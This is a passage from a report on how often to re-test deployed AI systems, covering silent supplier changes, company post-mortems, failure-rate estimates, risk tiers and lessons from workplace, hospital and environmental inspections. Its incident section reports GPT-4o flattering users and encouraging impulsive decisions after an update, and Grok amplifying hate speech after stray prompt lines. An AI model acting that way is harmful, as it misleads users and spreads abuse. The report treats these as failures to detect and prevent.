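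These checks are sensitive, but they don't measure harm. The method that sends an "x" can detect a single step of fine-tuning. In December 2025 the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at a supplier called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The move may not have affected any customer. But when the researchers slightly lowered a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, the monitor took 18 checks to detect the change. An alert is therefore a reason to run a short test, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

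Both methods cost little. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with the first method, at GPT-4.1 prices, and an average of $0.52 per endpoint with the second. The first method requires a supplier that reveals the probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on a large marketplace did. The second needs only the text of the answers, and the researchers found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

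Changes to serving software can also do damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. Two days after that change, 16% of requests were misrouted in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

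Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick this up, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two, and the company says it lacked a clear way to link the reports to its recent changes. A single dated record of all changes, including routine ones to server traffic, would have given investigators an obvious place to start.

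### Three updates that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

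OpenAI had run automated tests of the finished update's maths, coding, chat and personality, checked its safety, asked in-house experts to try it and given it to a small number of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The safety checks concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated results were generally good and the users liked it.

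The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing it on Monday. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code around Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and reproduced in full on the page *groks instructies*, the update accidentally gave Grok a set of old instructions. It was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. xAI blamed three of the old lines, which told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. The company said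 these lines led Grok to reinforce the views in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI says that it normally tests a new model alone and then again when connected to Grok, with its prompt and tools. It doesn't say whether it tested this particular update. The underlying model had not changed, so a process designed around new models could easily have let it through. A record of the official prompt would have missed it as well, because the extra lines came from elsewhere in the code. That is why the record needs the full text that reaches the model. Preferably software should capture that text automatically, since xAI blamed two other unwanted prompt changes that year on rogue employees, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

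**Anthropic, March and April 2026.** Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning, to shorten waiting times. Its tests had predicted slightly worse answers and much faster ones, so they didn't really miss anything. Anthropic misjudged which of the two its users cared about, and reversed the change on 7 April.
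- On 26 March it tried to save computing costs by deleting Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting it at every later turn, and Claude forgot why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that somebody had left and come back to, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it.
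- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. Later, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked vague and inconsistent. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

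The size of an edit is evidently a poor guide to its effect. A few old lines of text made Grok amplify hate speech, and a routine traffic adjustment greatly increased the reach of an existing bug. By contrast, two of the scaffolds that Gringras tested, each a substantial change to how a system works, lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The incidents are a biased sample because companies don't publish post-mortems of prompt edits that worked. Most small edits are probably harmless, but a company that records only changes above a certain size will sometimes fail to record a harmful one.

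### Estimating the failure rate

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of serious failures a year that changes introduce and no trigger catches. If a system changes $n$ times a year, and a share $q$ of those changes introduces such a failure, then

$$\lambda = nq.$$

If a system changes 40 times a year and 5% of those changes cause a serious failure, the expected number of serious failures per year, λ, is 40 × 0.05 = 2. This number is the starting point for calculating the interval between full evaluations.

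A deployer can take $n$ from the change record, adding one or two per endpoint for silent changes. The share $q$ is much harder to find, and there seems to be no published figure. The changelog study counted updates that might raise risk, which is a different quantity, and incident reports cover failures but not harmless changes. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the sycophantic one was among them and the other four were fine, $q$ would be 20%, but with only five updates, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

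A company therefore has to estimate $q$ from its own past re-tests. It counts the changes made between two successive full evaluations and the serious failures that appeared only in the later one. It leaves out failures that a trigger would have caught, and those that testers could also have found in the old version, since a new attack or a better test can expose an old weakness. It then totals both counts across all its pairs of evaluations and divides the failures by the changes, so two new failures in 40 changes give an estimate of 5%.

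The 5% figure depends on an assumption. The table uses the standard exact method for proportions, which assumes that every change is equally likely to cause a failure, independently of the other changes.

| Failures found | Changes covered | Estimate of $q$ | 95% range for $q$ | Range for λ at 40 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | 0.05 to 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 17% | 0.2 to 7 |
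| 10 | 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 9% | 1 to 3.6 |

At 40 changes a year, a team would need five years to record the 200 changes in the last row, and by then both the system and the tests would be very different. Most teams will have to accept a range like those in the first two rows.

A history without failures is also limited evidence that $q$ is low. If $m$ changes have produced no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for $q$ at about $3/m$. After twenty changes without a failure, $q$ could still be 15%, or six failures a year. The same rule applies to silent changes. Chauvin and colleagues saw none at OpenAI in 6.9 years of observation, but they could not rule out a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

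A new team with no data can start by treating a cautious guess as data. Suppose it begins with an imaginary history of one failure in 20 changes, perhaps based on a similar product. After 20 real changes without a failure, its estimate is one in 40, or 2.5%. After 20 real changes with two failures, it is three in 40, or 7.5%. The guess matters less as real results accumulate, and outsiders can see exactly how much weight it had.

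Imperfect tests make $q$ look too low. Let $p$ be the detection probability, the chance that one evaluation finds a serious failure that is present. If $k$ failures turn up in $m$ changes, a better estimate is

$$q \approx \frac{k}{pm}.$$

With two failures in 40 changes and a $p$ of one half, $q$ is 10% and λ is four. The correction can't help when $p$ is close to zero for some type of failure. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have run its release tests on any number of updates without learning much about sycophancy, because none of those tests measured it.

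A company that re-tests only the changes it is worried about will probably overstate $q$, and one that counts only the failures its customers report will understate it. If it can't re-test every change, it should choose which ones to re-test at random. It also needs to count changes the same way over time. If a team starts bundling four edits into each release, $n$ will fall and $q$ will rise, even if the system is just as safe as before.

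With enough data, a company can estimate $q$ separately for each kind of change. Suppose the 40 changes consist of 4 model updates, 10 changes to tools and 26 prompt edits, which cause a serious failure 20%, 8% and 1.5% of the time. The expected numbers of failures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which again makes about two. If the team then doubles its prompt edits, λ rises only to about 2.4, whereas applying 5% to every change would give 3.3. However, each separate estimate relies on even fewer past cases.

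A team with two failures in 40 changes could defend a λ anywhere from one failure every four years to nearly seven a year. The middle estimate of two a year is good enough for an assistant that drafts marketing copy, but it would be wiser to plan for closer to seven if the assistant can cancel insulin orders.

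## Assigning a risk tier

An assistant that drafts marketing copy and one that can cancel insulin orders may fail equally often, but the second could do far more harm, so they belong in different risk tiers. The tier helps set the interval between full evaluations, and it can also determine how thorough those evaluations must be, who carries them out and who may approve a release.

Banks already rate their AI in roughly this way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, described their practice in its *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024). Most banks considered the impact of a failure, the complexity of the system and how much they relied on it, including how much it could do without a person. *Guideline E-23*, which the Canadian regulator OSFI applies to banks and insurers from May 2027, lists similar factors. For AI systems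 in general, two more criteria matter: how soon somebody would notice a failure, and how close the model is to a dangerous capability.

### Five criteria

The company should assess severity first, judging it by the worst plausible failure rather than the typical one. Whether the harm can be reversed can matter as much as its size. A bank can refund a wrong payment of £10,000, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again. An off switch doesn't always make harm reversible either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load.

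The number of people exposed should mean the number of people one failure could seriously harm before someone stops it. This can be far smaller than the number of users. It can also be larger than staff expect, because a faulty model may repeat in every case a mistake that a tired clerk would make in only one.

Autonomy and permissions determine what the system can do without a person's approval. Permissions count even if the system has never used them. Human approval reduces the risk only if the person can check the action and stop it. The robot survey notes that people offer limited protection when they lack the information, time or authority to intervene. A clerk who approves 300 suggestions an hour, for example, has 12 seconds to check each one.

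The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more harm it does. In the job-interview agent described earlier, critical failures rose enough to spoil perhaps 1,100 more interviews a week, so a firm that took ten weeks to notice would have spoiled an extra 11,000. Some failures are also hard to notice. If a benefits tool wrongly rejects people, many will assume they weren't eligible and never complain.

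A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in helping to make a biological weapon, at which a developer has decided that it needs stronger safeguards. A model just below the threshold may cross it with a better scaffold or a larger token allowance. This criterion mostly concerns developers. A repairs assistant belongs in the top tier if tenants can persuade it to hack for them, but not merely because its underlying model is good at hacking.

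A company could start with levels like these and adjust the cut-offs to its own business:

| Criterion | Low (1 point) | Medium (2 points) | High (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | A refund or correction puts it right | Serious loss that takes months to repair | Death, lasting injury or other harm that nobody can undo |
| People whom one failure could seriously harm | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
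| Autonomy and permissions | A person checks every output before it takes effect | Acts alone, but staff can reverse its actions | Takes irreversible actions alone |
| Time before somebody notices | Up to a day | Up to a month | More than a month |
| Dangerous capabilities that users can reach | Well below every threshold | Near a threshold, or nobody has measured | At or above a threshold |

The tier excludes complexity, which the Singapore banks count, because complexity makes failures more likely and harder to find but no more harmful. It belongs in the estimates of the failure rate λ and the detection probability *p*. But if a system is so complex that reviewers can't tell which level applies, they should choose the higher one.

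Inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls such as monitoring, is a better basis for a test schedule than residual risk, which remains after the controls. OSFI bases its rating on inherent risk. Residual risk is useful for reports to senior managers, but OSFI does not expect it to drive oversight. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, MAS asked for both ratings in its 2025 draft guidelines. If a filter lowered a system's tier, the company would test both the system and the filter less often. Missing permissions can lower the tier, however, because an assistant with no access to the order system can't cancel an order, no matter how badly it behaves.

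### Keeping the rate of change separate

Fast-changing systems need more frequent tests, but adding rate of change as a sixth criterion can put a dangerous system in the same tier as a nearly harmless one. Suppose a company averages severity and rate of change, each scored out of three. Software that controls a dam's floodgates is dangerous but changes once every two years, so it gets 3 for severity and 1 for rate of change. A shop's recommendation tool is nearly harmless but changes daily, so it gets 1 and 3. Both average 2, which puts them in the same tier.

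The dam operator may have a good case for a longer interval between tests. But a lower tier would also bring shallower tests and a more junior approver, neither of which is justified.

There are also practical reasons to keep the rate of change out of the tier. The interval calculation already includes the rate through λ, so a tier that included it would count it twice. A company can also usually estimate λ only within a wide range, whereas it can say with some confidence whether an overdose can kill.

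### How other regimes turn tiers into intervals

The Seveso III directive, which the EU adopted in 2012, covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals. According to the European Commission, a site is upper-tier or lower-tier depending on the quantity it holds. The rate of change doesn't affect the tier, so a warehouse that has held the same large stock of chlorine for 20 years keeps its tier. Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years.

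Those intervals are defaults, and an authority may set others if it has systematically appraised the hazards of the sites. The appraisal must consider at least the possible harm to people and the environment and each operator's record of compliance. The directive also requires an extra inspection as soon as possible after a serious accident or near miss, and another within six months if inspectors find an important breach.

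The UK's food hygiene scheme has more tiers and sets them by points. The FSA, the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, lists the criteria: the type of food and processing, the number and type of consumers at risk, current compliance, the risk of contamination, and confidence in the managers. The total runs from 0 to 197. In Cornwall Council's *Guide to food inspection scores*, a business with 92 points or more is in category A and gets an inspection at least every six months. The interval is 12 months for category B (72 to 91), 18 months for C (42 to 71) and two years for D (31 to 41). For category E, with 30 points or fewer, councils can make alternative arrangements.

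The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) sets intervals by both tier and type of model. It also separates monitoring from validation, much as a developer might separate short tests from full evaluations.

| What is checked | Highest tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| EU chemical sites: visit | 1 year | 3 years |
| UK food businesses: inspection | 6 months | 12 months, 18 months, 2 years |
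| UAE scorecards for retail customers: validation | 1 year | 3 years |
| UAE scorecards for retail customers: monitoring | 3 months | 6 months |
| UAE rating models for wholesale lending: validation | 3 years | 5 years |
| UAE rating models for wholesale lending: monitoring | 1 year | 2 years |
| UAE models of possible trading losses: validation | 3 years | 4 years |
| UAE models of possible trading losses: monitoring | 3 months | 6 months |

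For the thorough checks in the table, the interval for the lowest tier is 1.3 to 4 times as long as for the highest. The type of model matters about as much. Banks must validate a lower-tier retail scorecard as often as a top-tier wholesale rating model, presumably because consumer lending changes faster. The CBUAE comes close to treating tier and rate of change as separate factors, since it separates fast-changing parts from slow ones even within a single model. For trading models, banks review the mechanics every three to four years but check the calibration and market data more often, and exceptional market volatility should prompt them to revisit every decision about the model.

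Canada and Singapore are less specific. Canada's OSFI says a model's rating should determine how often, how deeply and how widely a bank reviews it, but sets no intervals. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions are to work out how best to meet the final guidelines, given the nature and scale of their AI use. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the rules on oversight and risk systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over the life of a system start a year later.

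An AI company can borrow the structure of these schemes but not their inspection intervals. A system that changes 40 times a year goes through 20 changes between six-monthly checks and 120 between three-yearly ones, and few restaurant kitchens change that often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, reports that established risk-management standards were written for narrow AI, before today's general-purpose models existed, and that leading developers' safety practices often fit those standards badly.

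### A points score or the worst criterion

An organization can assign a risk tier by adding up a system's scores on all the criteria or by using only the system's worst score. The two methods can give very different tiers.

Suppose a small pediatric cancer ward uses an AI assistant to calculate chemotherapy doses. A wrong dose could kill a child, so severity scores 3 out of 3. One failure could seriously harm fewer than ten children (1), a pharmacist checks and approves every dose (1), an error might go unnoticed for a week or two (2), and the assistant gives nobody access to dangerous capabilities (1). The total is 8 out of 15, an average of 1.6. If 5 to 8 points is the low tier, 9 to 11 the medium tier and 12 to 15 the high tier, this system is in the low tier.

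A shop's chatbot might serve two million customers. Its mistakes are cheap to correct (1), it issues refunds that staff can reverse (2), the accounts department would notice errors within a month (2), and it offers no dangerous capability (1). If the shop counts every customer as exposed (3), the total is 9, which puts the chatbot a tier above the chemotherapy assistant. If it counts only people whom a failure could seriously harm (1), the total is 7. That corrects the chatbot's score, but the chemotherapy assistant is still in the low tier.

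Giving severity more weight would help, but only up to a point. Let $W$ be the sum of all the weights and $w$ the weight of one criterion. A system that is medium on everything scores $2W$. A system that is high on that one criterion and low on the rest scores $W + 2w$. The second total is larger only if

$$W + 2w > 2W, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \frac{W}{2}.$$

So a criterion needs more than half the total weight to lift a system, by itself, above one that scores in the middle on every criterion, and only one criterion can have that much. A company can choose weights that put a system in the top tier for lethal failures alone, or for dangerous capabilities alone, but it can't do both without also putting every middling system there.

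The worst-criterion rule puts the chemotherapy assistant in the high tier. It puts the chatbot in the medium tier because of its refunds and the delay in noticing errors, provided the shop has counted exposure properly. If the shop hasn't, the chatbot also goes in the high tier, so the rule works only as well as its levels are defined.

Under this rule, a single error of judgement can also put a system in the wrong tier. If reviewers wrongly mark each of five criteria as high one time in ten, independently, then $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, of harmless systems will be placed in the top tier. Testing them would take up expert testers' time that is needed for the dangerous systems. The rule also doesn't account for accumulated risk, because a system that is medium on all five criteria gets the same tier as one that is medium on a single criterion.

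Food hygiene shows both methods at work. The inspection interval depends on the total alone. In Cornwall's guide, a significant risk that food is contaminated with the bacterium that causes botulism, and that it survives processing and multiplies, adds 20 points. By themselves, 20 points would leave a business in category E, the lowest. (In practice, an inspector who found such a risk would probably mark the business down for compliance and management too.)

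The hygiene rating that customers see depends on both the total of three scores and the worst single score. In Derby City Council's *Food rating scoring explained* (2018), a total of up to 15 earns "very good" only if no single score is above 5. The caterers' association NCASS (2022) explains that a business with a score above the limit drops to the next rating whose limit it meets. Scores of 0, 0 and 15 therefore give "improvement necessary", three grades below what the total alone would earn.

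A similar combination suits AI systems. A system's worst rating on any criterion sets the lowest tier it can have. Points can then raise the system to a higher tier, for instance if it is medium on four or more criteria, but should never lower it. They can also show which systems within a tier to test first. Some harmless systems will get more testing than they need, but that mistake is less serious than leaving the chemotherapy assistant in the low tier. Evidence from inspections is needed to determine whether ratings of this kind predict actual failures.

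### Who assigns the tier

The team that builds a system knows it best and has the most to gain from a low tier, so it should propose the tier but not decide it. OSFI divides the work similarly. A reviewer independent of the developers may confirm or challenge the rating, and an approver, often a committee, affirms it. A small company without a separate risk department could ask someone from another team or an outside evaluator to review the tier.

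Someone independent should check low ratings as well as high ones. MAS found that banks required independent validation of their higher-risk AI, while most used peer review, scaled to the risk, for the rest. That is a sensible use of experts, but a system wrongly rated low then gets the weaker review, which is less likely to expose the mistake. Checking five criteria takes far less time than a full evaluation, so a company can have every rating independently checked.

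Developers and deployers will often need separate ratings for the same model, because the developer knows how close the model is to a dangerous-capability threshold, while the deployer knows what the system may do and to whom. A supplier's "low-risk" label alone doesn't determine the deployer's tier. OSFI expects banks to assign their own ratings to externally developed models, and CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's institutions will be accountable for AI in their services even when someone else built or runs it.

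### What to record

The record should let someone unfamiliar with the system reach the same tier, or see where they disagree. It should give the level, the evidence and any serious doubt for each criterion. An entry for the chemotherapy assistant might read: "Severity: high. A tenfold overdose can kill. Autonomy: low. The pharmacist recalculates every dose independently; we watched 50 checks on 3 March. Doubt: one pharmacist covers nights alone."

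The company also records who proposed the tier, who approved it and any objection they overruled. OSFI's list of minimum details also includes the version, the approved uses, the known limitations and the date of the next review. The approved uses are particularly important because reviewers can later compare them with how people are actually using the system. Under the UAE rules, banks must also report the dates of their latest checks to an oversight committee at least every quarter, which makes an overdue test hard to overlook.

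OSFI lets institutions exempt models with negligible risk from most requirements, but expects a robust process for approving and tracking the exemptions. An AI company should do the same, and keep exempt systems on the list so that it reconsiders them when their use changes.

### What reopens the decision

A new permission or use should trigger a review of the system's tier before it goes live. The pharmacy assistant could start in a low tier when it only looks up orders, but it moves to the top tier once it can cancel them. A new group of users or a new country can also raise the tier. MAS warns that approval in one jurisdiction should not automatically carry over to another, where the data and assumptions may differ.

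Other changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Tenants may begin to report gas leaks to an assistant designed for dripping taps, so that a missed message could endanger life rather than just cause a nuisance. The housing association will learn of this only if somebody regularly reads a sample of the conversations. User numbers can also pass a cut-off, so the company should set up an automatic alert for this. The tier decision should be reopened immediately if an incident or near miss is worse than the recorded severity, or if the developer reports that the underlying model has come close to a dangerous-capability threshold.

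Every tier also needs a review date, in case none of these events occurs or somebody misses one. OSFI would let the rating itself determine how often the bank reassesses it. That saves work, but it leaves a wrongly low rating in place the longest. Reviewing every rating yearly, including the exempt ones, would limit the damage and take little work.

A company should be quicker to raise a system's risk tier than to lower it. It can raise the tier on a credible report and investigate afterwards. Before lowering the tier, it should be able to point to a real change, such as engineers having removed a permission and tested that it no longer works. A year without incidents isn't enough, because there may have been incidents that nobody noticed.

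## How well risk scores choose what to inspect

Assigning a risk tier involves predicting where testing will prevent the most harm. Regulators have relied on such predictions for decades, and researchers have compared several with what happened later. Better scoring of American workplaces could have roughly doubled the number of injuries that inspections prevented. A score for English hospitals was wrong slightly more often than right.

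### Workplace inspections in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA surveyed workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. Each year it listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates and, separately, the next 7,000. Many local offices couldn't inspect a whole list, so they entered the number of visits they could manage, and OSHA's software picked that many workplaces from it at random.

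*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure what an inspection achieves. The workplaces on a list all had high injury rates, and the software picked among them at random, so any later difference between those picked and the rest should be due to the inspections. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (ones that keep somebody off work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Johnson and colleagues estimate the benefit to society at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA.

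The 9% estimate is quite uncertain. The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues covers 16,141 listings, each one workplace on one year's list. Workplaces the software picked had only about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than the others, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 7%. That comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because within four years OSHA had inspected 78% of the picked workplaces and 28% of the rest. Adjusting for this gives the 9% estimate.

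Two other analyses are weaker or inconclusive. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis planned in advance found a 3% reduction, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Labor Department, randomised 2,520 workplaces and found no significant effect, but it was so imprecise that it could rule out only very large effects, such as inspections cutting injury rates by more than 40%. An earlier study of random inspections in California, however, found a 9.4% fall in injury rates, according to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* in The Regulatory Review. Inspections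 probably do prevent injuries, though perhaps fewer than the headline figure suggests.

### Highest risk or largest benefit

The workplace with the most injuries is not necessarily the one where an inspection would prevent the most. If $R$ is the harm to expect without an inspection, and $a$ is the share of it that an inspection would avert, the benefit is

$$B = aR.$$

Suppose one warehouse is expected to have 20 serious injuries over the next five years, but its managers ignore inspectors, so a visit would prevent only 2% of them, or 0.4 injuries. Another is expected to have 12, but its managers would act on the findings, so a visit would prevent 10%, or 1.2 injuries. A regulator that targets the largest benefit rather than the highest risk would therefore visit the second warehouse instead of the first.

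Johnson and colleagues estimated both quantities by machine learning, from facts such as a workplace's industry, working hours, past injuries and earlier complaints. To predict $R$, they used the injuries at workplaces that the software had not picked. To predict $B$, they compared picked and unpicked workplaces with similar characteristics. They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted with the same number of inspections under different rules:

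| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit | 2.2 |

Targeting the highest risk therefore came very close to targeting the largest benefit. Using the simple four-year record, without machine learning, achieved three-quarters of the improvement that the best rule offered. Conversable Economist suggests this is because injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so a workplace can get onto OSHA's list through one bad episode that its managers have already put right. Part of the improvement probably also comes from choosing larger sites, where one visit can protect more people. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the predictions were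 of total injuries, which tend to be higher at large sites.

These estimates of what would have happened depend on assumptions. One is that workplaces behave as before if their chance of inspection rises but they aren't inspected. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing uninspected workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for OSHA's lists, and found no difference in later injuries. They also checked whether OSHA could have made useful predictions at the time. Models trained only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 did about as well on the lists from 2007 to 2010 as models trained on the whole decade. In that test, the highest-risk rule did slightly better than the largest-benefit rule, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

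Choosing the workplaces with the highest risk also has a practical advantage, because anyone can compare a workplace's predicted injuries with its actual ones. The predictions accounted for 68% of the variation among workplaces that the model had not seen. The benefit of inspecting a particular workplace can't be observed, because that would require knowing what would have happened both with and without a visit.

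An AI company can therefore rank its systems by expected harm, then adjust the ranking where it knows a test would change nothing. Suppose a clinic relies on an old triage tool whose supplier has gone out of business. If the clinic can't repair the tool and refuses to switch it off, another evaluation won't prevent any harm, however high the risk. It is more sensible to challenge the clinic's refusal than to move the tool down the ranking and ignore it.

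### Hospital inspections in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates more than 30,000 providers of health and social care in England. In 2013 it introduced a scoring tool called Intelligent Monitoring for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The tool combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. On each indicator, a trust got 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. Its risk score was its total points as a percentage of the maximum for the indicators that applied to it. If all 150 applied, the maximum was 300 points, and a total of 21 points, or 7%, put the trust in the highest of six risk bands.

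*Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections between October 2013 and September 2015. Large teams of specialists visited each trust, on average 77 days after its latest score, and the CQC then rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The table gives odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of a rating change with each extra percentage point of risk score. A ratio of 1 means that the score does not predict the rating.

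| Rating to predict | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Requires improvement or inadequate | 1.07 | 0.91 to 1.26 |
| Inadequate | 1.11 | 0.94 to 1.32 |
| Outstanding | 0.38 | 0.14 to 1.05 |

All three ranges include 1, and the last row is based on only two outstanding trusts. When Griffiths and colleagues treated the top three bands as high risk and the bottom three as low risk, inspectors had found poor care at 39 of 50 high-risk trusts (78%) and 43 of 53 low-risk ones (81%). The score was right 47.6% of the time, while assuming that every trust was performing poorly would have been right 80% of the time.

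The top band by itself did a little better. Of its 27 trusts, 6 were inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). Treating the top band as a warning of inadequate care would have classified 72.8% of trusts correctly. Assuming that no trust was inadequate would have classified 87% correctly but found none of the inadequate ones. A regulator that inspected only the top band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

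Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool cannot predict the outcome of inspections, but their data don't quite prove this. With only 13 inadequate trusts, the true odds ratio could be as high as 1.32 per point, in which case a trust scoring 7% would have about four times the odds of being inadequate as one scoring 2%. The CQC may also have brought some inspections forward because of tips that the score did not include, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. The study does show that the CQC had no good evidence for relying on the score to decide which trusts to inspect.

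*Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) identifies several likely causes. Most of the data described whole trusts, so good results at one hospital could hide bad ones at another. Figures often arrived months late. The tool gave every indicator the same weight, so the share of staff vaccinated against flu counted as much as the number of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. An earlier tool had used some 1,400 elaborately weighted indicators, but inspectors made little use of it because it was so complicated.

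The CQC then announced plans for a "more comprehensive surveillance model". Nearly a decade later it commissioned a review from the King's Fund, a health charity. *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CQC's analysis has changed little outside primary care since 2017. The review found no published evaluation of how well the current tool predicts risk. It also cites two studies by other researchers, one on hospital trusts and one on general practices, that confirmed the old tool's poor performance.

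Some results in the review are more encouraging. One study found that a score based on patients' comments on social media and review sites helped predict hospital ratings. In another, inspectors from one of the CQC's predecessors found more breaches at trusts with high risk scores than at trusts chosen at random. However, the inspectors knew which trusts had high scores and may have looked harder for breaches there. Fenney and colleagues also cite a review that found little evidence that, across regulation as a whole, risk-based approaches consistently achieve their aims.

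### Inspectors' judgement, lotteries and models

Even with a poor risk score, a regulator shouldn't necessarily choose every inspection at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an Indian environmental regulator that doubled the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than before. According to the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator cited these plants more than twice as often as the others but was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

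The regulator's own choices were much more concentrated. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those that staff expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of enforcement. From simulations with the model, they estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants' pollution. This fits Fenney and colleagues' account of the Dutch health inspectorate, which ran into serious problems when it moved risk assessment from local to national teams because it lost the local staff's informal knowledge. An AI company could similarly let engineers and support staff nominate systems for an early test, even if those systems have low risk scores.

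Models sometimes choose what to inspect better than experienced staff do. The E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, trained a model on nearly two decades of records from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to predict which sites would break hazardous waste rules. The model outperformed the agency's choices on past data, but officials were not convinced, so the lab and the EPA ran a field test. Inspectors visited some sites chosen by the model and some chosen in the usual way. They found violations at an 82% higher rate at the model's sites, at no extra cost, and the EPA decided to use the model nationwide. The lab was evaluating its own model, and the test measured how many violators inspectors found rather than how much pollution they prevented. Still, the lab tested its model on new inspections, which the CQC did not do before putting its tool into use.

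Evidence from old records alone is weaker. The US Clean Water Act covers more than 300,000 facilities, and regulators can inspect fewer than 10% of them a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance* describes how Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) used each facility's characteristics and history of violations to predict which ones would fail an inspection. They estimated that regulators could find twice as many violations without inspecting more often. But their models were trained on past inspections, and inspectors may have chosen those facilities for reasons the data don't include. If so, the predictions could be wrong for facilities that inspectors hadn't visited, and only new inspections could reveal the errors.

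A model's results also depend on what its designers choose to predict. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* examined prototype models for reducing violations of the Clean Water Act and found that technical choices, including how to define the facilities to focus on, could create or reduce unequal treatment of different communities. An AI company faces a similar choice when it defines a "serious failure". For example, if it counts only outages and wrong payments, its score will direct testers away from systems that leak personal data.

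### Why some scores work

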